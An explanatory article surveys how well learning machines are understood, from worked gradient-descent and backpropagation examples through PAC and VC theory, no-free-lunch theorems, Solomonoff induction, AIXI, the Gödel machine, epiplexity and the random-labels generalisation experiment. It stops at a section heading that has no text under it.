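# How well learning in machines is understood, and whether it can be programmed from first principles

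## What a learning machine is and what understanding it would mean

A learning machine is a system that gets better at a task through experience. An ordinary computer program follows fixed rules written by a programmer, whereas a learning machine contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that changes them in response to examples. Most learning machines in wide use, including chatbots, speech recognisers and image classifiers, are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic steps using parameters at every step. The largest have hundreds of billions of parameters. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses networks with many layers.

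The code that trains a network can be very short, and students learn to write it. But engineers mostly find out by experiment which settings will make the network learn well and what it will be able to do once trained. It is an open question whether anyone knows, or could come to know, the principles of learning well enough to derive a good learning machine on paper.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered how to program a computer to pass for a human in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. To speed this up, he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the mechanism would be easy to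 program. He didn't expect to get it right the first time, so the experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another, much as evolution tries out mutations. Turing thought this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it. He also expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, and engineers still work in roughly this way.

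### The working parts

There is a second reason for not programming by hand, besides the labour: for many tasks nobody knows the rules. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its *Introduction*, takes the case of a phone that must notice when someone says "Alexa". The microphone delivers roughly 44,000 measurements a second, and the program must turn them into a yes or a no. The textbook's authors admit that they could not write such a program from scratch. People can recognise the word, though, so they can collect recordings and label them, and a learning machine can work from the labels. It needs four parts:

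- data, here the recordings with their labels;
- a model, which is a formula with parameters in it, so that each setting of the parameters gives a different program;
- a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are;
- an update rule, which is the formula by which the system changes its parameters after each experience.

A machine small enough to work by hand has all four parts. Its task is to learn y = 2x, and its data are a single example, x = 1 and y = 2. The model is "multiply x by w", with one parameter w, which starts at 0. The loss is ½(w − 2)², half the squared gap between the model's answer and the right one. The update rule is gradient descent, which moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The slope of this loss is w − 2. The rule multiplies the slope by a step size, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result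 from w. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first steps are as follows.

| Step | w | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.62 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.312 | −1.62 |
| 3 | 0.542 | 1.063 | −1.458 |

Each step removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after t steps w equals 2(1 − 0.9ᵗ). After 50 steps, w is about 1.99. A learning rate of 1 would reach the answer in a single step. A rate of 2.5 would send w to 5, then to −2.5, then to 8.75, further from the answer each time. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone must choose before training starts.

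Learning changes w but not the update rule. Turing noticed that some readers would find this paradoxical, since a machine's rules ought to describe everything it will ever do, and learning seems to change them. He answered that the rules changed by learning are more modest and temporary than the fixed ones, and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

### Layers and backpropagation

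Practical networks arrange their parameters in layers. *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, by the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, describes the standard arrangement. Each unit, called a neuron, multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and adds a further number called a bias. It then passes the total through an activation function, commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, extra layers would add nothing, because multiplying by w and then by v is the same as multiplying once by vw.

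Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, including weights many layers from the output. Backpropagation computes all these slopes in one backward pass through the network, whereas nudging each weight in turn and measuring the change in loss would take a separate run for each weight. It relies on the chain rule of calculus, by which rates of change along a path multiply. In *microgpt*, a guide to a very small language model, Karpathy gives the example that if a car goes twice as fast as a bicycle, and the bicycle four times as fast as a walker, the car goes eight times as fast as the walker.

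Take the earlier task and give the model two layers, so that it first computes h = wx and then answers vh. Let w start at 0.5 and v at 1. (The activation function can be left out here, since it would not alter a positive h.)

1. Going forward, the program finds h = 0.5 and an answer of 0.5, and stores both. The right answer is 2, so the loss is 1.125.
2. Going backward, it starts from the slope of the loss with respect to the answer, which is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.
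3. The slope for v is −1.5 times the stored h, or −0.75.
4. The slope for h is −1.5 times v, or −1.5, and multiplying by x = 1 gives −1.5 for w as well.

With a learning rate of 0.1, v becomes 1.075 and w becomes 0.65, and the answer rises from 0.5 to about 0.70. If a value affects the loss by more than one path, the program adds the contributions from each path. In Karpathy's example, the result is ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. The slope for a is 4, because the product ab contributes 3 and the added a contributes 1. The slope for b is 2, since b appears only in the product.

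Computing all the slopes takes at most a fixed multiple of the work needed to compute the function once, however many parameters there are, according to the review *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024). Specialists call this the cheap gradient principle. The method needs extra memory, because the backward sweep uses intermediate results from the forward one. In the worst case, according to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), storage grows in proportion to the number of operations.

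*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure for networks of neuron-like units and noted that, as a side effect, the units in the middle of the network came to represent important features of the task. Nobody had specified what these units should compute. Researchers now call this feature learning. It causes much of the difficulty in understanding trained networks, because the programmer chooses the arithmetic of the middle layers but not what they come to represent.

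### Training error and test error

The aim of training is generalisation, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee this, just as memorising the answers to past exam papers does not guarantee passing the next exam.

The toy machine can fit its training data exactly and still be wrong on new inputs. If we add a second parameter, so that the model is wx + b, and keep the single example x = 1, y = 2, any w and b that add up to 2 fit the data exactly. The model is now overparameterised, meaning that it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data. If both parameters start at 0, gradient descent changes them by equal amounts and ends at w = 1, b = 1. The training loss is zero, but at x = 3 the model outputs 4, and the correct value is 6. If w starts at 1 and b at −1, the same rule on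 the same data ends at w = 2, b = 0, which is right for every x. The training loss is zero here too, so the two solutions can't be distinguished by it. The starting point and the update rule together determine which solution the learner reaches. They give it an inductive bias, a built-in tendency towards some solutions over others that fit the same data.

The chapter *Generalization* in *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the standard definitions of training error, the average loss over the training examples, and generalisation error, the average loss over an endless supply of fresh examples from the same source. Nobody can calculate generalisation error exactly, because nobody knows the full distribution the examples come from. Engineers therefore keep some examples out of training and use the error on this test set as an estimate. The estimate assumes that future cases will resemble past ones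 statistically. If the source shifts, engineers can't use the test error to estimate the error on future cases without a further assumption about how the source shifted.

An engineer who tries many designs and keeps the one with the best test score has in effect used the test set for training. This problem affects any field that proceeds by trial and error. The usual remedy is to set aside a third portion of the data, a validation set, for choosing between designs. *Generalization* concedes that in practice people reuse test data for years, which blurs the boundary between training and test data.

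A network must be trained before held-out data can be used to test how well it generalises. Low training error does not indicate whether a model will generalise well if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of labels, as deep networks are.

### Three levels of understanding

When people say that they do or do not understand learning machines, they may mean any of three things.

- Writing the rule: stating the model, the loss and the update rule exactly enough for a computer to carry them out.
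- Predicting the outcome: saying before training, from the code and the data, how well the system will perform and what it will have learned.
- Deriving the design: working out from principles which architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers and connections), which data and which settings will do a given job well.

We have all three for the machine with one weight. The rule can be written in one line. The formula 2(1 − 0.9ᵗ) gives the outcome at every step without running the machine, and the same algebra shows that the best learning rate is 1. Larger machines can be judged by this standard, even if they fall short of it.

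Programmers have known how to write the rule for decades. Karpathy's program implements a small but complete version of the kind of model behind ChatGPT, including its training procedure, in 200 lines of Python without outside libraries. It has 4,192 parameters, trains on about 32,000 first names in about a minute on a laptop, and then produces plausible new names such as "kamon" and "karai". Industrial systems add a great deal of engineering, but Karpathy holds that none of it alters the core algorithm. The tutorial *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) takes readers with no prior knowledge as far as working pseudocode. It does not cover how to train the network in practice, though it calls effective training essential to the success of deep learning.

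People can write the code for a learning machine without understanding what the code produces. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They and their students understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights that anyone can inspect, but nobody they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. Researchers have since made progress at reading trained networks, but that is different from predicting what training will produce.

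Lillicrap and Kording also give a reason not to expect a theory of learning to predict too much. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact set of rules for Go. Most of what a capable network learns comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary facts (balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children often hold them) that no theory of learning could supply in advance. We can reasonably ask a theory to predict coarser things, such as how low the loss will go, which abilities will appear, and whether training will fail. Researchers can also forecast such things by training small models and extrapolating the trend. These forecasts can be very useful, but they depend on measurements that have to be repeated when the architecture or the data change.

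Even the loss of Karpathy's tiny model shows the difference. It starts near 3.3 and falls to about 2.37 over 1,000 steps. The starting value follows from theory, since a model that guesses evenly among 27 symbols (26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name) has a loss equal to the natural logarithm of 27. The final value came from running the program.

Designs, too, are found largely by experiment. Karpathy writes that at industrial scale, the right learning rate and related settings depend on the size of the model, the composition of the data and the number of examples per step. Mistakes can waste millions of dollars, so teams run many smaller experiments before a large one. A method of deriving designs would save much of that expense. It would also reduce the experiments needed in each round of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better successor,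 which helps build the next.

Even the most hopeful theorists acknowledge the gap. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is on its way, but opens by conceding that present training methods were "discovered largely through trial and error rather than first principles". The open problems it lists cover both levels still in question. No framework can yet predict reliably, in realistic settings, how steeply a model's loss will fall as the model and its data grow. No one knows in general why some update rules work better than others on large language models, or how many hyperparameters a theory could eliminate.

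Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity, not to a lack of access. They stress that a researcher can record every weight, slope and intermediate value in a training run, which is more than most sciences can measure of their subject matter. The complexity begins as soon as there are two layers. In the worked example above, the slope for w depended on v and the slope for v depended on w, so the error no longer shrank by the same fraction at each step. A large network has billions of weights that depend on one another in this way, and it learns from data that nobody has managed to describe in simple terms.

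## Theorems about learners in general

One way around this complexity is to prove theorems that hold for very broad classes of learner, whatever their architecture or update rule. Mathematicians have done this since the 1960s. Some theorems give a number of examples that is sufficient for learning. Others show that no learner does well on every problem, or set an upper limit on the mistakes a mathematically defined ideal learner can make.

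### Learning from a random sample

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, tried to do for learning what the theory of computation had done for mechanical calculation. He defined learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming. To learn a concept, such as "table", the learner must acquire a program that decides whether a given thing falls under it. The learner receives examples at random, with frequencies it does not know. In some versions it can also ask an oracle, such as a human expert, about cases it chooses.

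Valiant required only that the learner produce, with high probability, a program that is right on nearly all cases from the same source as its examples. Researchers now call this "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. He allowed for errors because a random sample may be unrepresentative and will probably miss some rare cases. He also required the learner to finish in a feasible time, meaning that the number of steps may grow only as a polynomial (roughly, a fixed power) of the size of the problem and the accuracy demanded.

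Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn that holds a huge number of marbles of S kinds. He proved that drawing 200 × (S + ln 100) marbles is enough to be 99% sure that the kinds drawn make up at least 99% of the marbles in the urn. For ten kinds, that is about 2,900 draws. The result holds whatever the proportions of the kinds.

Valiant proved that several classes of logical formula are learnable in this sense, but he also gave a reason to expect limits. A good encryption scheme is easy to compute for anyone who has the key, but attackers without it can't work out a program for it, even after seeing the encrypted versions of many messages they chose. If such schemes exist, as cryptographers believe, then no feasible method can learn every function that is easy to compute. He thought a teacher might therefore have to break complicated concepts into simple ones and put these in order, much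 as a programmer would.

### How many examples are enough

The simplest PAC theorem concerns a learner that chooses from a finite list of hypotheses, H, which includes the truth. Let ε be the error rate that the user will tolerate, and δ the risk of failure that the user will accept. In the notation of lecture notes from the University of Illinois, the learner has enough examples if their number n satisfies

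n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, give a short proof.

1. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a bad hypothesis fits one random example is less than 1 − ε.
2. The chance that it fits n independent examples is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
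3. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εn).
4. Setting this no higher than δ and solving for n gives the formula.

With enough examples, the learner can pick any hypothesis that fits them all. Suppose there are 2²⁰ hypotheses, or about a million, and the user wants at most 5% error with 99% confidence. The natural logarithm of 2²⁰ is 13.9 and that of 100 is 4.6, so 18.5 / 0.05, or about 370 examples, are enough. The number is small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so doubling the list adds only 14 examples.

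The same count applies to a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power 32,000,000 possible settings, and the formula gives about 444 million examples as enough to train it. Engineers get good results from networks of this size with a small fraction of that number. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since fewer examples than it gives may also be enough, but it makes the theorem useless for predicting how such a network will perform.

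The looseness comes from step 3, which treats all settings of the weights alike and allows for the possibility that the learner picks the worst one that fits. The count leaves out the inductive bias of gradient descent, which favours some fitting settings over others. Large networks can fit labels assigned at random, so the size of the class can't by itself explain why they do well on real labels.

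### VC dimension

Counting also fails when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Blumer and colleagues take the example of learning what "medium build" means for men, supposing it covers weights from 150 to 185 pounds and heights from 5'4" to 6'0". On a chart of weight against height, the concept is a rectangle, and there are infinitely many rectangles. The learner can draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the men labelled "medium build". It will then be wrong only about men who fall inside the true rectangle but outside its own.

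To limit the gap, Blumer and colleagues mark out a strip along each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to contain a fraction ε/4 of all men. If the sample includes a man in every strip, the error is at most ε. The chance that n men all miss a particular strip is at most (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, so (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5% error and 99% confidence, that is about 480 men, whatever the distribution of heights and weights.

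The general theory replaces the number of hypotheses with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of flexibility named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of concepts shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some concept in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Intervals on a line can shatter two points but not three, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. The VC dimension of upright rectangles is 4. Sets made of any number of separate intervals can shatter arbitrarily many points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

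Blumer and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial and mathematically pathological cases, a class is learnable from a number of examples fixed in advance by ε and δ if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, it is enough to have as many examples as the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). For the rectangles, this gives about 5,100 examples, ten times the number from the argument with strips. Bounds from general theorems are often this much larger, because their proofs can't rely on what is special about one problem.

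The theorem guarantees good results from any hypothesis in the class that fits the sample, but finding one may take too long, which Blumer and colleagues treat as a separate question. The theorem also assumes that the true concept belongs to the class. They show why some such restriction is necessary by taking d points that the class can shatter and making them equally likely. For any point outside the sample, half of the concepts that fit the sample label it yes and half label it no, so on average over those concepts, no learner can do better than guess there.

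### No free lunch

If the class contains every possible function, the same argument applies to every case outside the sample. This is the basis of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and k possible labels, and every function from inputs to labels is equally likely. Then for any learning algorithm and any choice of training inputs, the expected fraction of errors on the remaining inputs is exactly (k − 1)/k, which is one half when there are two labels.

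*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Someone has tried six kinds and found none tasty. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, which leaves four possibilities. One learner extends the pattern and predicts that neither will be tasty, while another predicts the opposite.

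| Truth about the two untried kinds | Errors if the learner predicts "neither tasty" | Errors if the learner predicts "both tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

A third learner with mixed predictions would also average one error in two predictions. Changing the results for the first six kinds makes no difference, because the same four possibilities remain.

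Engineers often choose the algorithm that does best on held-out data, as in cross-validation. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that choosing the one that does worst works equally well, averaged over all possible functions. He also proved that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large sample do not together guarantee a low error on inputs outside the sample.

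This is consistent with the PAC theorems because the two kinds of theorem measure different things. In the oatmeal example, if H contains all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds, the PAC formula requires about 200 random bowls for 5% error and 99% confidence. By then the learner has very probably tried all the kinds that come up often, and it can memorise the answers. The PAC guarantee covers all future bowls, most of which will be repeats, whereas Wolpert counts only the kinds that the learner has never tried. Photographs and sentences rarely repeat exactly, so memorising is of little use for them, and a PAC guarantee has to rest on a smaller H and on the assumption that it contains the true labelling.

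The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all functions are equally probable, so it does not rule out learning in the actual world. The assumption amounts to deciding every label by an independent toss of a fair coin, so the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. Lattimore and Hutter point out that on this assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. They do accept from the theorem that no algorithm can learn every problem from data alone, so every algorithm needs a bias. They add that many standard methods take the bias as a separate input, a set of hypotheses chosen by the user. Theorists can then prove that a method does about as well as the chosen set allows.

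In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that nobody has to believe that all problems are equally likely, and describes that assumption as a tool for proving other results. One such result is a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how well its biases match the problems that actually occur. He warns that pointing out that some problems are more likely than others does not show which algorithm suits the real world.

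Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence about the kind of structure the world has. They used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of data tables on many subjects, and most sets of labels took up far less space than random labels would. They also turned tables of data, such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into pictures and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still generalised, although the pictures had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 strongly favoured number sequences that a short formula could generate, and untrained networks with random weights did too, to a lesser degree. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity, and that one kind of learner can therefore work for many problems.

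Wolpert replies to an earlier argument of this type that it assumes a particular distribution of problems, which is consistent with his theorem. A designer can't derive a good learner from logic alone, and needs at least one fact about the data. The experiments suggest that this fact has to do with simplicity, but their results aren't precise enough to calculate how well a given network will do.

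### Solomonoff induction

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had already proposed a precise version of this assumption in 1964, and he intended it to suit any problem with structure. It is a form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string on some fixed general-purpose computer. A million ones in a row have a very short program, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than a list of them.

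Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence as follows.

1. Take every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far.
2. Give a program of length L the weight 2^(−L), so that each extra bit of length halves the weight.
3. Add up the weights of the programs that continue with 0, do the same for 1, and convert the two totals into probabilities.

As a toy case, suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 14 bits long and writes 010101 followed by only ones. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 16/17, or 94%. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program no longer fits the data.

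Suppose that a program of K bits describes the true source of the data, including the probabilities of any random events. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that, because the mixture includes this program, it gives every sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source gives it. In logarithms, this means that the mixture's total loss is guaranteed to be at most K bits more than that of someone who knew the true source, however long the sequence is. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits Solomonoff with a similar limit on squared errors. The squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities add up, on average, to no more than K ln 2. If the source has a description of 1,000 bits, this average total is at most 693 over an unlimited future, so the predicted probabilities must eventually come very close to the true ones.

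Lattimore and Hutter note that the bound doesn't specify when the errors will occur, which matters to someone who has a fixed training set and gets no more feedback. They examined that case using Solomonoff's weights in place of equal ones. They proved that some algorithm then has an expected error below one half, a result they call "extremely weak". In one of their examples, the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first bit. If the training set consists of the first eight strings, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong about every remaining string. A random choice of training strings would probably avoid this, so both the learner and the data have to be suitable.

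No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. It would have to determine which of infinitely many programs will ever print the data, and no procedure can do this for every program. A computer can approach the right answer by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't calculate how close it has come.

A long-standing objection is that the length of a program depends on the computer or programming language it is written for. The usual answer is that switching from one general-purpose computer to another changes every K by at most a constant, the length of a translating program. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* adds that this constant is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for a short sequence one can always pick a computer that makes any chosen continuation the most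 probable. It argues that the problem disappears for long sequences, and suggests lengthening the data by putting existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, in front of them.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on one minimal reference computer and represent each person's background knowledge separately. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors trained to imitate the ideal one. If such a predictor falls short of the ideal, changing the reference computer can multiply the effect of the shortfall by about 4^c, where c is the length in bits of the program that translates between the two computers. The paper emphasises that the guarantee keeps its form, but for a translator of only 100 bits the factor is about 10⁶⁰. For a real learner with limited data, a constant this large could make the guarantee worthless.

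### AIXI and the Gödel machine

Solomonoff induction makes predictions but takes no actions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI model extends it to an agent that receives observations and rewards from an environment and chooses actions. At each step, AIXI considers all possible sequences of actions up to some horizon and uses a weighted mixture of environments to predict the reward from each. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, observes the result and starts again. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) reports a theorem by Hutter that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment in the mixture and better than AIXI in at least one.

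AIXI needs unlimited computation at each step. Hutter therefore defined a limited version, AIXI(t,l), which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps each. Before acting, it searches all proofs up to a chosen length for programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. It then runs up to 2^l of these for every action. If l is 1,000, each program can have only about 125 characters of code, far fewer than even Karpathy's 200-line language model, yet there could be 10³⁰¹ programs to run.

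These agents learn about their environment, but their basic procedure stays fixed. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to improve all of its own software, including the part that looks for improvements. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, such as a standard learning algorithm, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function specifying what it should maximise.

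1. The ordinary program interacts with the environment, while the proof searcher runs alongside it.
2. The searcher generates short programs, called proof techniques, and runs each for a limited time. A technique can add axioms to a proof, apply rules of inference to earlier lines and read the machine's current state. These instructions permit only valid steps.
3. A technique can also write a candidate program, called a switchprog, that would rewrite some or all of the machine's code.
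4. A checking instruction tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. This is a statement that running the switchprog at a certain time will yield higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
5. If it is, and enough time remains, the machine runs the switchprog. Otherwise the search goes on.
6. After a rewrite, the new code takes over. It may include a different proof searcher, or none.

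Schmidhuber proved that any such rewrite is globally optimal in a particular sense. A target theorem takes into account the possibility that accepting a small improvement would make the machine miss a larger one, because "continuing to search" includes finding and using any better rewrite later. The theorem also covers the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites. The optimality result is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher, and it requires the axioms to be consistent.

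The proof search makes the design impractical. Schmidhuber's suggested searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their length, halving a technique's share for each extra bit. A successful technique of 100 bits, about a dozen characters, that would take one second if run alone could take the searcher around 10³⁰ seconds. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Schmidhuber describes the search as having an optimal order of complexity, which is true because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the task. He criticises Hutter's methods for hiding enormous constants in the same way, and argues that a Gödel machine can remove its own by rewriting its searcher, but the machine must first use the slow searcher to find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

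A Gödel machine can start with any theorem prover, and a better one would help, but the axioms must also imply something useful to prove. Suppose the machine's ordinary program is a neural network, and a new update rule would make the network learn faster. To adopt the rule, the machine needs a proof from its axioms about the environment that the rule will increase expected utility. That requires a theorem about how the network will learn from a certain kind of data, and researchers lack the ability to predict the outcome of training in this way. The machine can use such a theorem only if its axioms imply it. Schmidhuber's examples of easy proofs concern a different type of change. In one, the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead. In another, it stops a long preparatory calculation and starts pressing a lever that is known to give a reward.

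Some useful changes cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements that it cannot prove for this reason. He argues that this should not worry anyone, since humans can't do much without a proof either. But people regularly adopt changes to learning machines because they worked in tests. Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" similarly kept changes to itself that had been followed by faster rewards and undid the others. A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, also relies on tests instead of proofs.

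AIXI and the Gödel machine are the closest anyone has come to programming general learning from first principles, and the Gödel machine is also the closest for self-improvement. Hutter and Schmidhuber define their machines exactly and prove that anything meeting the definition has certain properties, but this is far from a design that someone could build and expect to work. The Gödel machine's optimality theorem holds even if the machine never finds a proof and so never replaces its initial program. Its performance then depends entirely on that program, and the theory doesn't explain how to write a good one.

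### Learners with limited computing time

The assumption of unlimited computation also affects what counts as structure in the data. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string that looks random, for example 256 bits into a million. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is small, at most the combined length of the seed and the generator, so Solomonoff induction would predict it almost perfectly after limited losses. But if the generator is secure, no feasible method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. This is the same obstacle that Valiant found in encryption. Low Kolmogorov complexity is therefore not enough to make data learnable in practice. The evidence from Goldblum and colleagues avoids this difficulty because they compressed their data with neural networks that computers can run.

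Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of structure for learners with limited computing time. They consider every program that assigns probabilities to the data and runs within a time limit. For each program, they add its length to the average number of bits needed to encode the data using those probabilities. The program with the smallest total is the best explanation available within the limit. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy. Roughly, epiplexity is the part of the data that a learner can turn into a model, and time-bounded entropy is the part that looks like noise to it.

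A string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either, because a tiny program can generate it. Finzi and colleagues proved that for learners limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator, like the coin tosses, has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

The measure also helps with a puzzle about AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains hardly any information beyond them. Yet the network is large, and it plays far better than anyone could by reading the rules. A player with unlimited time could work out every good move from the rules, but one with limited time benefits from patterns computed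 in advance. A time-bounded measure can count those patterns as information.

Nobody can search through all programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Their simpler method measures the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the losses on successive symbols were 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the area would be 3 + 1 = 4 bits. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly. Finzi and colleagues found that higher epiplexity tended to go with better performance on tasks unlike the training data. They use this to help explain why training on text carries over to other tasks more broadly than training on images.

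They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model takes in, not whether that structure will be useful for a particular task. The mathematical theory is also at an early stage. Assuming that secure cryptography is possible, they proved that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is only about 30, whereas the epiplexity they estimate for some natural data grows much faster, as a power of the amount of data. These estimates come from training networks of various sizes and keeping the one that gives the shortest total description.

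## Experiments on why large networks generalise

For a large network, the PAC formula requires thousands of times more examples than engineers need in practice. Theorists hoped to close this gap with a better measure of a model class's flexibility than its size or VC dimension. An experiment published in 2016 showed that no measure of the class alone could close it.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every training picture with a random one, then trained standard image classifiers without changing their architectures, update rule or hyperparameters. They used photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. The networks memorised the random labels, although one would expect training to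 stall or slow down badly when the labels have no connection with the pictures.

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |
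| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The small version of Inception, an architecture for recognising images, has 1.65 million weights. It took only a little longer to memorise random labels than to learn the true ones, but with random labels its test accuracy was no better than guessing. The networks tested could also fit pictures made of random pixels.

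This result defeats every bound that depends only on the model class and the number of examples. The small Inception network shows why.

1. Such a bound has to hold for any source of data, including one that labels pictures at random.
2. On that source, the network gets none of the training pictures wrong and about 90% of the test pictures. A valid bound on the gap between the two errors must therefore be at least 90 percentage points.
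3. Restoring the true labels changes neither the class nor the number of examples, so the bound is still at least 90 points.
4. With the true labels, the actual gap is only 14 points.

Counting only the networks that gradient descent can reach doesn't help, because gradient descent reached the memorising networks too. Another approach, uniform stability, measures how much a learner's output can change when one training example changes. It also fails, because it doesn't depend on whether the labels are true or random.

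Engineers often add regularisers to keep a network simple. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. Zhang and colleagues found that regularisers help but aren't the main reason networks generalise. When they removed all the regularisers, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still about 600 times better than guessing. With weight decay, the small Inception network could still memorise random labels, although another architecture, AlexNet, could not.

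With only some of the labels corrupted, the network again fitted every training label, right or wrong, and its test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels increased. Statistics textbooks warned that a model which fits noisy data exactly will usually predict badly. Researchers now call it benign overfitting when such a model predicts well.

### Bounds that use the trained weights

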